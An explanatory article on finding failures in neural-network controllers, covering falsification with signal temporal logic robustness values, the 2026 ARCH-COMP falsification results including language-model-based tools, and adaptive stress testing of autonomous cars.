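# Falsification testing and internal inspection as ways to find failures in learned controllers

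## What is a learned controller, and what counts as a failure?

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical or simulated system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. Engineers train it on recorded data or by trial and error instead of writing its control rule by hand. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a vehicle, a chemical reactor or a wind turbine. Engineers can look for unsafe behaviour in two broad ways. Falsification runs the controller and the plant together, usually in simulation, and searches for conditions under which they break a formal requirement. Internal inspection examines the numbers inside the network.

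Traditional controllers fail too, but their designers can usually point to the part that is meant to prevent a given failure. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared 31 traditional and 31 AI-enabled controllers built in Simulink, a modelling environment that is standard in the car and aerospace industries. In one example, a traditional controller for an electric motor contains blocks that encode the control law and others that cap the current. The AI-enabled version replaces these with a single learned block. Blocks that enforce limits are largely missing from the AI-enabled models in the study, although practitioners expect to find them there. Any remaining limits result from training, and an engineer can't find them by reading the diagram.

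### The closed loop

A controller and its plant form a closed loop. The controller receives the plant's current state and sends a command, the command changes the plant's state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of all the signals over one run.

Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example because the system is small and well studied. The version used here comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) defines it in full. One car follows another on a straight road. The following car's controller is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds, the network receives five numbers: the speed the driver has set (30 m/s), the desired time gap to the lead car (1.4 s), the following car's own speed, the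 distance to the lead car, and the relative speed of the two cars. It outputs one number, the commanded acceleration.

The car does not reach that acceleration at once. If *a* is the actual acceleration, *c* the commanded one and *v* the speed, the benchmark's equation for the rate at which *a* changes is

rate of change of *a* = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*²

The last term represents air drag. Without it, the difference between actual and commanded acceleration would shrink by about 63% every half second, or every five commands. When a braking command comes late, the car therefore loses more than the tenth of a second between commands.

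In the test scenario, both cars are driving safely when the lead car suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2. The lead car starts 90 to 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts 10 to 11 m along it at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so they are initially 79 to 100 m apart. For the next 5 seconds, the distance between them must never fall below a safe distance of 10 m plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which is 52 m at 30 m/s. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that this network meets the requirement from every starting point in those ranges, so the violations described below are invented.

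### Why an error is not yet a failure

Suppose the cruise network commands an acceleration of −1 when −2 would have been right. If the cars are 100 m apart, the error hardly matters, because the next command, a tenth of a second later, can make up for it. If the distance is barely above the safe limit, the same error may break the requirement. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) makes the same point about a fast drone, for which a given prediction error is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway.

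Chakraborty and Bansal also give the example of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading relative to that line. A simple fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. Failure means ending up 10 m or more from the centre line. They computed the set of starting states that lead to failure, first with the real network and then with exact estimates in place of the network's. The set was larger with the real network, and the difference was greatest near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and pointing away from the centre, the image shows little of the runway and the network's estimates are badly wrong. Some starting states led to failure even with exact estimates.

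Errors can also build up, because each output changes the next input. A network can therefore drive badly even if it does well on an open-loop test, in which researchers feed it recorded inputs and compare its outputs with known good answers. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran a driving network in a photorealistic simulator and measured how far its planned paths were from a human driver's path. The median distance was 1.2 m in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that the car completed. Closeness to the human path therefore does not protect against collisions, though the comparison doesn't show that imitating a human driver causes them, because the two groups of plans come from different situations. When the researchers smoothed the middle part of each plan, its average distance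 from the human path changed by about 3 cm, while the closed-loop driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop performance depends on what it measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems tested both ways. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. A newer open-loop score, which checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight systems. That sample is also small, but the result suggests that tests on recorded data are more informative when they score the consequences of a plan.

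The distinction also matters for warning systems. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a classifier to recognise images that lead a taxiing aircraft into closed-loop failure. The classifier did better than a detector based on the size of the network's prediction error.

### Writing the requirement down

To count failures, researchers need a specification, a formal statement of what every trajectory must satisfy. Many of them write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality about the signals at a single moment. For the cruise controller the predicate is

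distance − 10 − 1.4 × speed ≥ 0

and the left-hand side is the margin, the number of metres to spare. Larger formulas combine predicates. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give a grammar in which four constructions are enough. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are

predicate | not φ | φ and ψ | φ until[a,b] ψ

where [a,b] is an interval of time, counted from the moment at which one evaluates the formula. The other common operators are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" stands for "not (not φ and not ψ)". "Eventually φ" stands for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ", which is to say that φ never fails. The whole cruise requirement then reads: always[0,5] (distance − 10 − 1.4 × speed ≥ 0).

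Engineers can nest operators to express more than a simple limit. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assembled a benchmark of nine industrial control systems and wrote several requirements for each. Their cruise controller must keep the safe distance for 50 seconds. Under a separate recovery requirement, whenever the car comes closer than the safe distance plus 0.2, it must be back above that distance within one second, which in STL is "always[0,50] (if too close, then eventually[0,1] far enough)". The car must also reach a speed of at least 1 at some point, because otherwise a controller could satisfy every safety requirement by standing still.

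### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict treats a car that is 1 cm too close the same as one that is 30 m too close, so it doesn't help a search tell which trajectories came nearer to a violation. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proposed replacing the verdict with a robustness value, a number that measures how far a trajectory is from breaking its specification. A negative value means a violation. A year later, Donzé and Maler restated the idea as a short set of rules, one for each operator.

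| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate f ≥ 0 | f is at least zero at t | the value of f at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum of φ's values over that interval |
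| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum of φ's values over that interval |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b, and φ is true from t until then | for each candidate moment, the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value up to then; the result is the maximum over all candidates |

The rules for "always" and "eventually" follow from the rules for "and" and "or". "Always" joins all the moments in the interval with "and", so its value is the minimum over those moments. "Eventually" joins them with "or", so its value is the maximum, and one good moment is enough. To evaluate a formula, a program starts with the predicates and works outwards.

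Here is the calculation for a cruise-control trajectory of three samples, with made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short. A real simulation would record many more samples.

| Sample | Distance (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79 | 30 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Second | 60 | 28 | 49.2 | 10.8 |
| Third | 45 | 24 | 43.6 | 1.4 |

The robustness value of "always safe" is the minimum of the margins, which is 1.4 here, so the trajectory satisfies the requirement. If the last distance were 42 m instead of 45 m, the last margin and the robustness value would both be −1.6. The trajectory would then violate the requirement, and the starting conditions and lead-car braking that produced it would be a counterexample, even though the cars would still be 42 m apart. A failure in this sense is a breach of the written requirement, which may forbid more than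 accidents, or may allow some accidents if it is badly written.

The size of the robustness value matters as well as its sign. Donzé and Maler state that if the value is *r*, any other trajectory whose predicate values differ from the original's by less than *r* at every moment gets the same verdict. In the example, a disturbance that changes each margin by less than 1.4 m cannot make the safe run unsafe. The guarantee applies to the margin, not to the raw signals. If the car were travelling at 25 m/s instead of 24 m/s at the last sample, the safe distance would be 45 m and the margin would be gone, so an extra 1 m/s of speed has the same effect on the margin as losing 1.4 m of distance.

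The robustness value is coarse in other ways too. Under "always", it depends only on the worst moment, so a run with margins of 27, 10.8 and 1.4 scores the same as one that stays at 1.4 throughout. It also ignores timing. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with a requirement that a signal become positive at some point within a window. One signal is positive for most of the window, another spikes briefly, and a third rises just before the deadline. If all three reach the same peak, they get the same value, although a slight delay would make the third violate the requirement. Donzé and Maler therefore defined a separate measure of how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, have since proposed a measure for sampled signals that covers changes in value and shifts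 in time together.

### What a tester can see

Methods for finding failures differ in how much access to the system they require. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. To test the cruise controller this way, the tester chooses the starting positions and speeds and the lead car's braking, runs the simulation and reads the trajectory. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews many such methods.

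Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as gradients, which show how a small change in an input would change the result. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, used linearizations, which are simple approximations of how the closed loop responds to small changes near a point on its trajectory. Simulink can produce these automatically, so the method doesn't need an explicit description of the network's architecture to work out which change to the input would lower the robustness value. "Gray-box" can also mean that the plant is known and the controller is not, as in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021).

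White-box access means seeing the full network, including every weight. The cruise controller has fewer than two thousand weights, but it is still hard to understand because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "brake when the gap closes".

Internal inspection is any method that reads a network's weights or activations in order to find or explain failures. The weights are fixed once training ends. An activation is the value that a unit inside the network takes on a given input, so activations change from one control step to the next. Researchers put these internals to four uses:

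- **Explaining behaviour:** they work out which features of the input a unit or group of units responds to, and how those features affect the command.
- **Warning at run time:** they monitor activations while the controller is operating, looking for patterns that tend to come before a failure.
- **Guiding a search:** they use gradients or activations to choose which input to simulate next.
- **Proving bounds:** they calculate from the weights a range that the network's output cannot leave for a whole set of inputs.

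Falsification searches for a violation of the specification, while interpretation tries to explain what the network computes. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes falsification as a search for an unsafe execution, as opposed to a proof that none exists. One counterexample is enough to show that the simulated system breaks its specification, and anyone with the same simulator can rerun it to check, but a search that finds nothing does not show that the system is safe. Through interpretation, an engineer might discover that a unit in the cruise network tracks the relative speed of the two cars, and still not know whether the car ever gets too close. The run that ends at 42 m shows that it does, but not which part of the network's computation caused it.

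## How does falsification search for a violation?

Falsification turns the hunt for a counterexample into an optimisation problem, in which the search tries to push the robustness value below zero. The basic algorithm, as Song and colleagues set it out, needs only black-box access. Each round has four steps:

1. The search chooses an input signal.
2. A simulator runs the closed loop with that input and records the trajectory.
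3. A monitoring program computes the trajectory's robustness value.
4. If the value is negative, the search returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser uses all the values so far to propose the next input.

If the search uses up its simulation budget, the number of runs it may make, it reports that it found no violation.

An input such as the position of an accelerator pedal over 50 seconds can take infinitely many shapes, so a tester must first reduce it to a short list of numbers, a step called input parameterisation. The tester picks a few moments, called control points, at which the search sets the signal's value, and a rule for filling in the signal between them. For example, the signal might stay constant until the next control point or follow a smooth curve.

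*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example using a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The search sets the throttle (0 to 100) at seven evenly spaced points over 50 seconds and the brake (0 to 325) at three, so each input is a list of ten numbers. The requirement, called AT1, is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so its robustness value is 120 minus the top speed in that window. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three points, the car reaches 119.6 and the value is about 0.4, because the throttle starts to fall at 16.7 seconds, before the window ends. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2, so the value is about −0.2 and the input is a counterexample.

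The choice of parameterisation can decide whether a search succeeds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes two input formats used in the competition's category for falsification tools. The first lets each team choose its own parameterisation, while the second requires every tool to use the same signals, which are constant between evenly spaced points. One requirement says that the transmission must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it. Uniform random sampling, which draws every input at random and ignores the robustness values, found a violation in one of ten trials with the free format and in all ten with the fixed format. A likely reason is that a signal that jumps can force two gear changes in quick succession.

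Control points work well for a pedal, but a controller that steers by camera needs a different method, because what the camera sees depends on where the car has already driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, search over the car's surroundings instead. They use a motion-planning method from robotics to grow a tree of tests, each a small change to an earlier one, so the simulator only has to update part of the earlier run. In their experiments on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural network controller, their method outperformed the alternatives they tried.

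### What the robustness value can hide

The optimiser receives only one number per run, and that number can leave out information the search needs. The best-known case is the scale problem, in which a signal with large numerical values masks one with small values.

Another transmission requirement, AT6a, is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the highest car speed. A run breaks the requirement only if both numbers are negative. Here are three invented runs.

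| Run | Highest engine speed (rpm) | Highest car speed in first 4 s | Engine part | Car part | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,200 | 30 | 1,200 | 5 | 1,200 |
| B | 4,200 | 34 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| C | 2,900 | 30 | −100 | 5 | 5 |

Run B is closer to a violation than run A, because the car has almost reached 35, but both runs get the same value. The value gives the optimiser no information about the car's speed until the engine speed has dropped to about 3,005 rpm. If an engineer recorded the engine speed in thousands of rpm, the engine part would be 1.2 in both runs, and the values would be 5 for run A and 1.2 for run B. Changing the units would be enough to distinguish the two runs, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

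When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its value is the smaller of their margins, so the signal measured in smaller numbers tends to determine it. Suppose a requirement keeps the engine below 4,750 rpm and the car's speed below 120. A run that reaches 4,700 rpm and a speed of 80 has margins of 50 and 40. The value is 40, the speed margin, although the engine is within about 1% of its limit and the speed is a third below its own.

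*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses a bandit algorithm, a standard way of dividing tries between options with unknown payoffs. For a formula whose two halves are joined by "and" or "or", the algorithm chooses which half to work on next based on how much progress each has made. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, extends this idea to a tree of sub-formulas. It chooses which to pursue using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It computes robustness values only for the chosen sub-formulas and a plain true or false for the others, so it never has to compare values on different scales, such as 1,200 and 5.

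The optimiser also has difficulty with plateaus, where changing the input does not change the robustness value and so gives it no direction to follow. In the AT1 example, the last two throttle points come at 41.7 and 50 seconds and have no effect on the first 20 seconds, so the value is flat in two of the ten dimensions. The problem is worse for gear requirements, since gears take only whole-number values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the robustness value for these requirements sticks at fixed levels such as 0.5.

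### Ways of choosing the next input

The simplest optimisers work by trial and error. Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the change if the robustness value falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the value, mostly early in the search, which lets it escape from inputs where every small change would raise the value. CMA-ES, the optimiser inside ForeSee, draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest values, and draws again.

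Engineers can also give the optimiser hints. The tool ATheNA applies simulated annealing to a weighted average of the robustness value and a score that its developers write for each requirement. For AT1, the handwritten score rewards high throttle and light braking and has a weight of 60%.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it puts more effort into choosing what to simulate. It fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of every untested input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates an input with a low prediction or high uncertainty. Ψ-TaLiRo, the competition entry that uses this method, tests all the requirements for a system together, since a run aimed at one may also give information about another. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026)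 points out that Bayesian optimisation has trouble with long lists of inputs.

A surrogate is an approximation of the system that takes little compute to run, so a search can try many inputs on it. ARIsTEO was designed for models that take hours to simulate. It runs the real model once and uses the result to fit a simple formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. It then searches for an input that makes the formula's output violate the requirement, and runs the real model on that input. If the real model doesn't violate the requirement, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the formula and searches again.

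FlexiFal, which Kundu and colleagues built, has two kinds of surrogate. One is a neural network, which FlexiFal can search with the many existing algorithms for attacking neural networks. When an attack yields a false counterexample, FlexiFal removes it from the search space and continues. The drawback is training, which took four hours and ten million data points for the transmission. The competition entry uses the other kind, a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the input. Each branch of the tree tests one number in the input, so the path to the leaf with the lowest prediction describes a region, such as "first throttle value above 90 and first brake value below 20". FlexiFal runs random simulations inside that region and retrains the tree on the results.

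FalCAuN replaces the system with a finite machine. For the transmission, it allows only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325), which can change every two seconds. It learns the machine from the system's responses, as a table of states with an output and a next state for each input. A model checker then searches the table for a path that breaks the requirement. FalCAuN can reuse the table for other requirements on the same system. The method can miss what happens between the sampled moments, so the competition's organisers could not confirm some of its counterexamples.

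The methods so far all choose a complete input before the simulation starts and score it only after the run ends. CRLFal instead uses reinforcement learning to build the input during the simulation. A neural network picks the next piece of the input, the simulator advances, and a monitor scores how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. That score is the network's reward, so the network gets feedback at every step.

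GLLMPro, introduced in 2026, uses a large language model, GPT-5, to generate test inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs, and the earlier tests with their robustness values. The model returns up to eight candidates at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, repeated or outside the permitted range, and these do not count towards the simulation budget.

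### The 2026 competition

Each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Because the teams used their own computers, the competition compares success rates and numbers of simulations, not running times. Teams also submitted the inputs they had found, and the organisers replayed these in a separate program to check that each input was within the permitted range and broke the requirement. The checker rejected one input because the team had kept a throttle value just below the limit of 61.2, but the exported file rounded it to exactly 61.2.

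With the fixed input format, uniform random sampling violated 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials. It needed 18.8 simulations on average to find an input that pushed the engine above 4,750 rpm within ten seconds, and 1.5 to violate one of the gear requirements. Success on these 15 requirements is therefore weak evidence that a search method is good. Some optimisers did worse than random sampling. On AT6b, a variant of AT6a with a higher speed limit and a longer window, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, Ψ-TaLiRo in six and ARIsTEO in four.

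The methods differ more clearly on hard requirements. The next table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for three such requirements, again with the fixed format. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Tool | Method | AT1 (car speed) | CC4 (chasing cars) | Magnet controller, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No guidance | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate formula | 0 | 0 | 1 |
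| ATheNA | Annealing with handwritten hints | 0 | 1 | – |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 8 | – |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the formula | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 | – | 10 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1 | 0 |

FlexiFal has no results for these three. FalCAuN doesn't support the fixed format, but it found a violation of AT1 in every trial using its own inputs, after 448 simulations.

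AT1 is hard because even full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.2. The driver must keep the throttle almost fully open and stay off the brake for the whole 20 seconds, and uniform sampling practically never draws such an input. A sampler that used only extreme values would do far better. In the ten-number version above, it would pick the right extremes for the first four throttle points and the first two brake points once in 64 tries on average. ATheNA had a hint to press the throttle but still failed in all ten trials, apparently because it didn't get close enough to the extreme.

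CC4 involves five cars in a row. The search controls only the first, and the other four follow by a fixed rule. A violation occurs when, for half a minute, the gap between the last two cars drops below 8 at least once in every five-second stretch. The search can cause this only indirectly, through the cars in between. CRLFal found a violation in eight trials with a budget of 100 simulations instead of 1,500. Its successful runs took 44 simulations on average, compared with 523 for ForeSee's.

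The third requirement concerns a neural network that holds a magnet in the air at a chosen height. Whenever the magnet strays from that height by more than a set tolerance, it must come back within the tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second. The tolerance is 0.005 plus β times the chosen height, so for a height of 2 it is 0.065 with β = 0.03 and 0.085 with β = 0.04. Violations are harder to find with the looser tolerance. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials with β = 0.03 and in four of ten with β = 0.04.

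The rows do not rank the tools fairly. Ψ-TaLiRo had 1,500 simulations to share among all the requirements on a system, while the others could use that many on each requirement. Its figures also date from the 2025 edition. ATheNA's developers wrote their hints after studying the models. The averages can mislead too, because they leave out failed trials. On another chasing-cars requirement, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random sampling 397, but ATheNA succeeded in three trials and random sampling in six. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

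The competition is also a limited test of learned controllers, because most of its systems use traditional controllers. Besides the magnet, the main exception is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, and no 2026 entrant reported violating the condenser's requirement.

### How much do language models already know?

In all ten trials, GLLMPro's first simulation violated AT1. An ordinary optimiser could do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first run. The prompts, however, kept the benchmark's original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", and GPT-5's training data includes a great deal about cars. It may also include material about these benchmarks, which have been public for years.

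Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured the effect of such clues with a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier. Its barest prompt lists the inputs by number and gives only their past robustness values. With that prompt, a small model, GPT-5 nano, found a violation of AT1 in nine out of ten trials, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the researchers added the signal names and the requirement, it found one in every trial, after an average of 1.4 simulations. An open-weight model wrote in its reasoning, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

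Prior knowledge about cars therefore explains much of the speed but not all of the success. Even without names, the small model found a violation where random sampling had failed to find one in 1,500 simulations, perhaps because it tries extreme values early. The extra information doesn't always help, either. On one chasing-cars requirement, the model succeeded ten times with the bare prompt, using an average of 12 simulations, and five times with the prompt that included names and the formula, using an average of 59.

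With a larger model, GPT-5 mini, and a budget of 100 simulations, LLM-Falsifier matched or beat the best 2025 competition tool on 14 of 21 requirements. It did badly where names carry little meaning. For the magnet controller with the stricter tolerance, it found a violation in only one of ten trials, after 97 simulations, while random sampling found one in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. With β = 0.04, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation. GLLMPro found one in every trial, but it needed 170 simulations on average, more than LLM-Falsifier was allowed. Its inputs were also simpler, because the fixed format lets the chosen height take just three values in 40 seconds.

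The approach is most attractive when simulations are slow. Each round on the transmission took about 82 seconds because of GPT-5 mini's long reasoning, so running fewer simulations did not necessarily make the search faster.

### Are learned controllers harder to falsify?

Song and colleagues built an early benchmark that pairs traditional controllers with learned ones for the same plants. They ran four optimisers, including CMA-ES and simulated annealing, 30 times on each controller, with a maximum of 300 simulations. The requirement was always the system's hard safety limit.

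For a chemical reactor, each optimiser found a failure in the traditional controller in at least 28 of the 30 trials, but none ever found one in any of the three learned controllers. For automatic parking, no optimiser found a failure in the traditional controller, while both learned controllers failed in the first simulation of every trial. The choice of optimiser could matter just as much. One learned controller for an engine's fuel supply failed in all 30 trials with global Nelder-Mead and in none with simulated annealing. The traditional controller for the same engine never failed with Nelder-Mead but failed nine times with annealing.

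Song and colleagues concluded that existing tools, designed for traditional controllers, are not effective enough on learned ones. They suggested that a search guided by a logical formula may be poorly suited to controllers that are statistical and hard to interpret. Their results could also mean that some of the learned controllers were safer. In random tests of the water tank and the steam condenser, the traditional controllers overshot their targets and broke the safety limit, while the learned ones gave steady commands. Because nobody knew in advance which controllers had violations, a search that found none could mean either that the search was weak or that the controller was safe.

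The magnet controller is a better test of progress because violations are known to exist. In the 2024 competition, ForeSee found a violation of the β = 0.04 requirement in six of ten trials, after 964 simulations on average, and Ψ-TaLiRo found none. Kötz and colleagues have since reported finding violations in all ten trials, with an average of 2.4 simulations. Their method trains a neural network to predict how the system's state changes from moment to moment, then converts the network into a short formula. A solver uses the formula's gradients to compute an input that should break the requirement, and the simulator tests that input. If the input doesn't break the requirement, the method adds the new run to the training data.

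Gradients are of little use with the ordinary minimum and maximum, which depend on one moment only, so Kötz and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. For the maximum of values a₁ to aₘ, the formula is

max ≈ (1/k) × log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

Every moment now affects the result a little, but the result is less accurate. With k = 2, the setting they use, the "maximum" of 1 and 1 is about 1.35. A larger k brings this value closer to 1 but makes the problem harder to solve.

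Part of the gain probably comes from freer inputs. The competition's rules for the magnet require at least three seconds between jumps in the chosen height, even when teams design their own signals. The solver's inputs had no such limit, and its counterexamples work by moving the target so often that the magnet has no time to settle. In the competition's 2025 edition, FReaK, another surrogate-based tool, found a violation of the same requirement in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. FReaK approximates the system with linear equations in a larger set of variables, for which a solver can find the worst trajectory directly.

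## How is the search done for autonomous driving?

The benchmarks in the previous section have simple inputs, such as a throttle and a brake. For a driving system, the input is a scenario, which is a stretch of road with traffic, pedestrians, weather and traffic lights. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) shows how a search can represent a scenario in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each scenario lists the tested car's route, the path and starting time of every other vehicle and pedestrian, the fixed obstacles, the weather, and the length of each traffic-light phase. The search changes some of these values, runs the simulator, and keeps the most promising scenarios, such as those in which the tested car came closest to another vehicle. The search can also look for failures other than crashes. In one demonstration, a driving system stood still for a long time because it had mistaken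 a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

Real drivers react to the car in front of them, and a simulation that leaves this out produces misleading crashes. *AETHER* (2026) compares 656 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the other vehicles repeated recorded movements, and in the other they reacted to the tested car. Four end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn sensor data into a planned path, drove the tested car. With reacting traffic, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell by 0.28 per run on average, while collisions that were its fault hardly changed. In the replayed traffic, nearly all the collisions with other vehicles that were not the planner's fault were rear-end crashes, and the tested car had seldom braked hard beforehand.

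Controllers that steer by camera are also harder to test because they need realistic images. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to render 5.4 seconds of video for six cameras, which is too slow for a search that needs thousands of runs. A faster option is to leave out the images and add errors to the sensors' position and speed readings.

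### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on software that prevents aircraft collisions, treats the environment as an opponent that makes a move at every time step, such as changing a pedestrian's acceleration or adding sensor noise. Formally, this is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which each action leads to a new state and earns a reward. Standard methods for such problems, including reinforcement learning and tree search, can look for the opponent's best sequence of moves.

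In their survey, Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which looks for any violation, from the search for the most likely failure under a probability model of the disturbances. Adaptive stress testing does the latter. Estimating how often a system fails overall requires different methods.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their reward depends on what has happened by each time step:

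| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| A collision has occurred | 0 |
| Time has run out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian |
| Neither | −log(1 + M) |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is compared with normal variation. If the pedestrian walks straight on and the sensors are exact, M is 0 and the step has no penalty. The penalty rises to 0.69 at M = 1 and 2.3 at M = 9.

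The search maximises the total reward over the run. The penalty for running out of time is so large that a run ending in a collision scores better than one that doesn't, even if its disturbances are very unusual. Among runs that end in a collision, the one with the least unusual disturbances scores best. Before the search has found a collision, the distance term helps by giving a higher score to runs that end with the pedestrian closer to the car. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 m away scores −13,000 at the last step, and one that ends 10 m away scores −20,000.

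Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, explain why the reward uses a logarithm. The probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their individual probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If each step's reward is the log-probability of its disturbance, the total reward therefore ranks whole runs by likelihood. The expression with M stands in for that log-probability. The search may settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. It also needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. In the crossing experiment, the model assumed that, on average, a pedestrian walks straight ahead whatever the car is doing.

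The car in that experiment had a target speed of 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road. A simple car-following formula, not a neural network, controlled the car. It treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind, and ignored anyone still on the kerb. At every step the search chose six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the measured position and velocity. Koren and Alsaif's team tried two search methods, Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning with a neural network.

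| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Reward, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

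Tree search and reinforcement learning both found collisions in all three scenarios. Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions and took fewer steps. The reduction in steps ranged from a factor of about two in the second scenario to about 1,600 in the third. Tree search was at a disadvantage because it chose seeds for a random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. It therefore couldn't remove small sensor errors, which added up over a run.

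The middle scenario was the most useful. The pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, which is why the reward is so close to zero, and the car hit them because it had ignored them until they stepped into the road. A designer could fix this by making the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. In the first scenario the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues acknowledged that such a crash doesn't show a designer what to change.

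### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, objected that the original method tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided and keeps finding the same kind. They tested the original method with two cars, two pedestrians and a broad definition of failure, which included coming within half a metre of a pedestrian. In all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian had moved too close to the lead car, which had typically stopped well before the crossing. The search was still rewarded for these failures because its reward formula does not depend on who is at fault.

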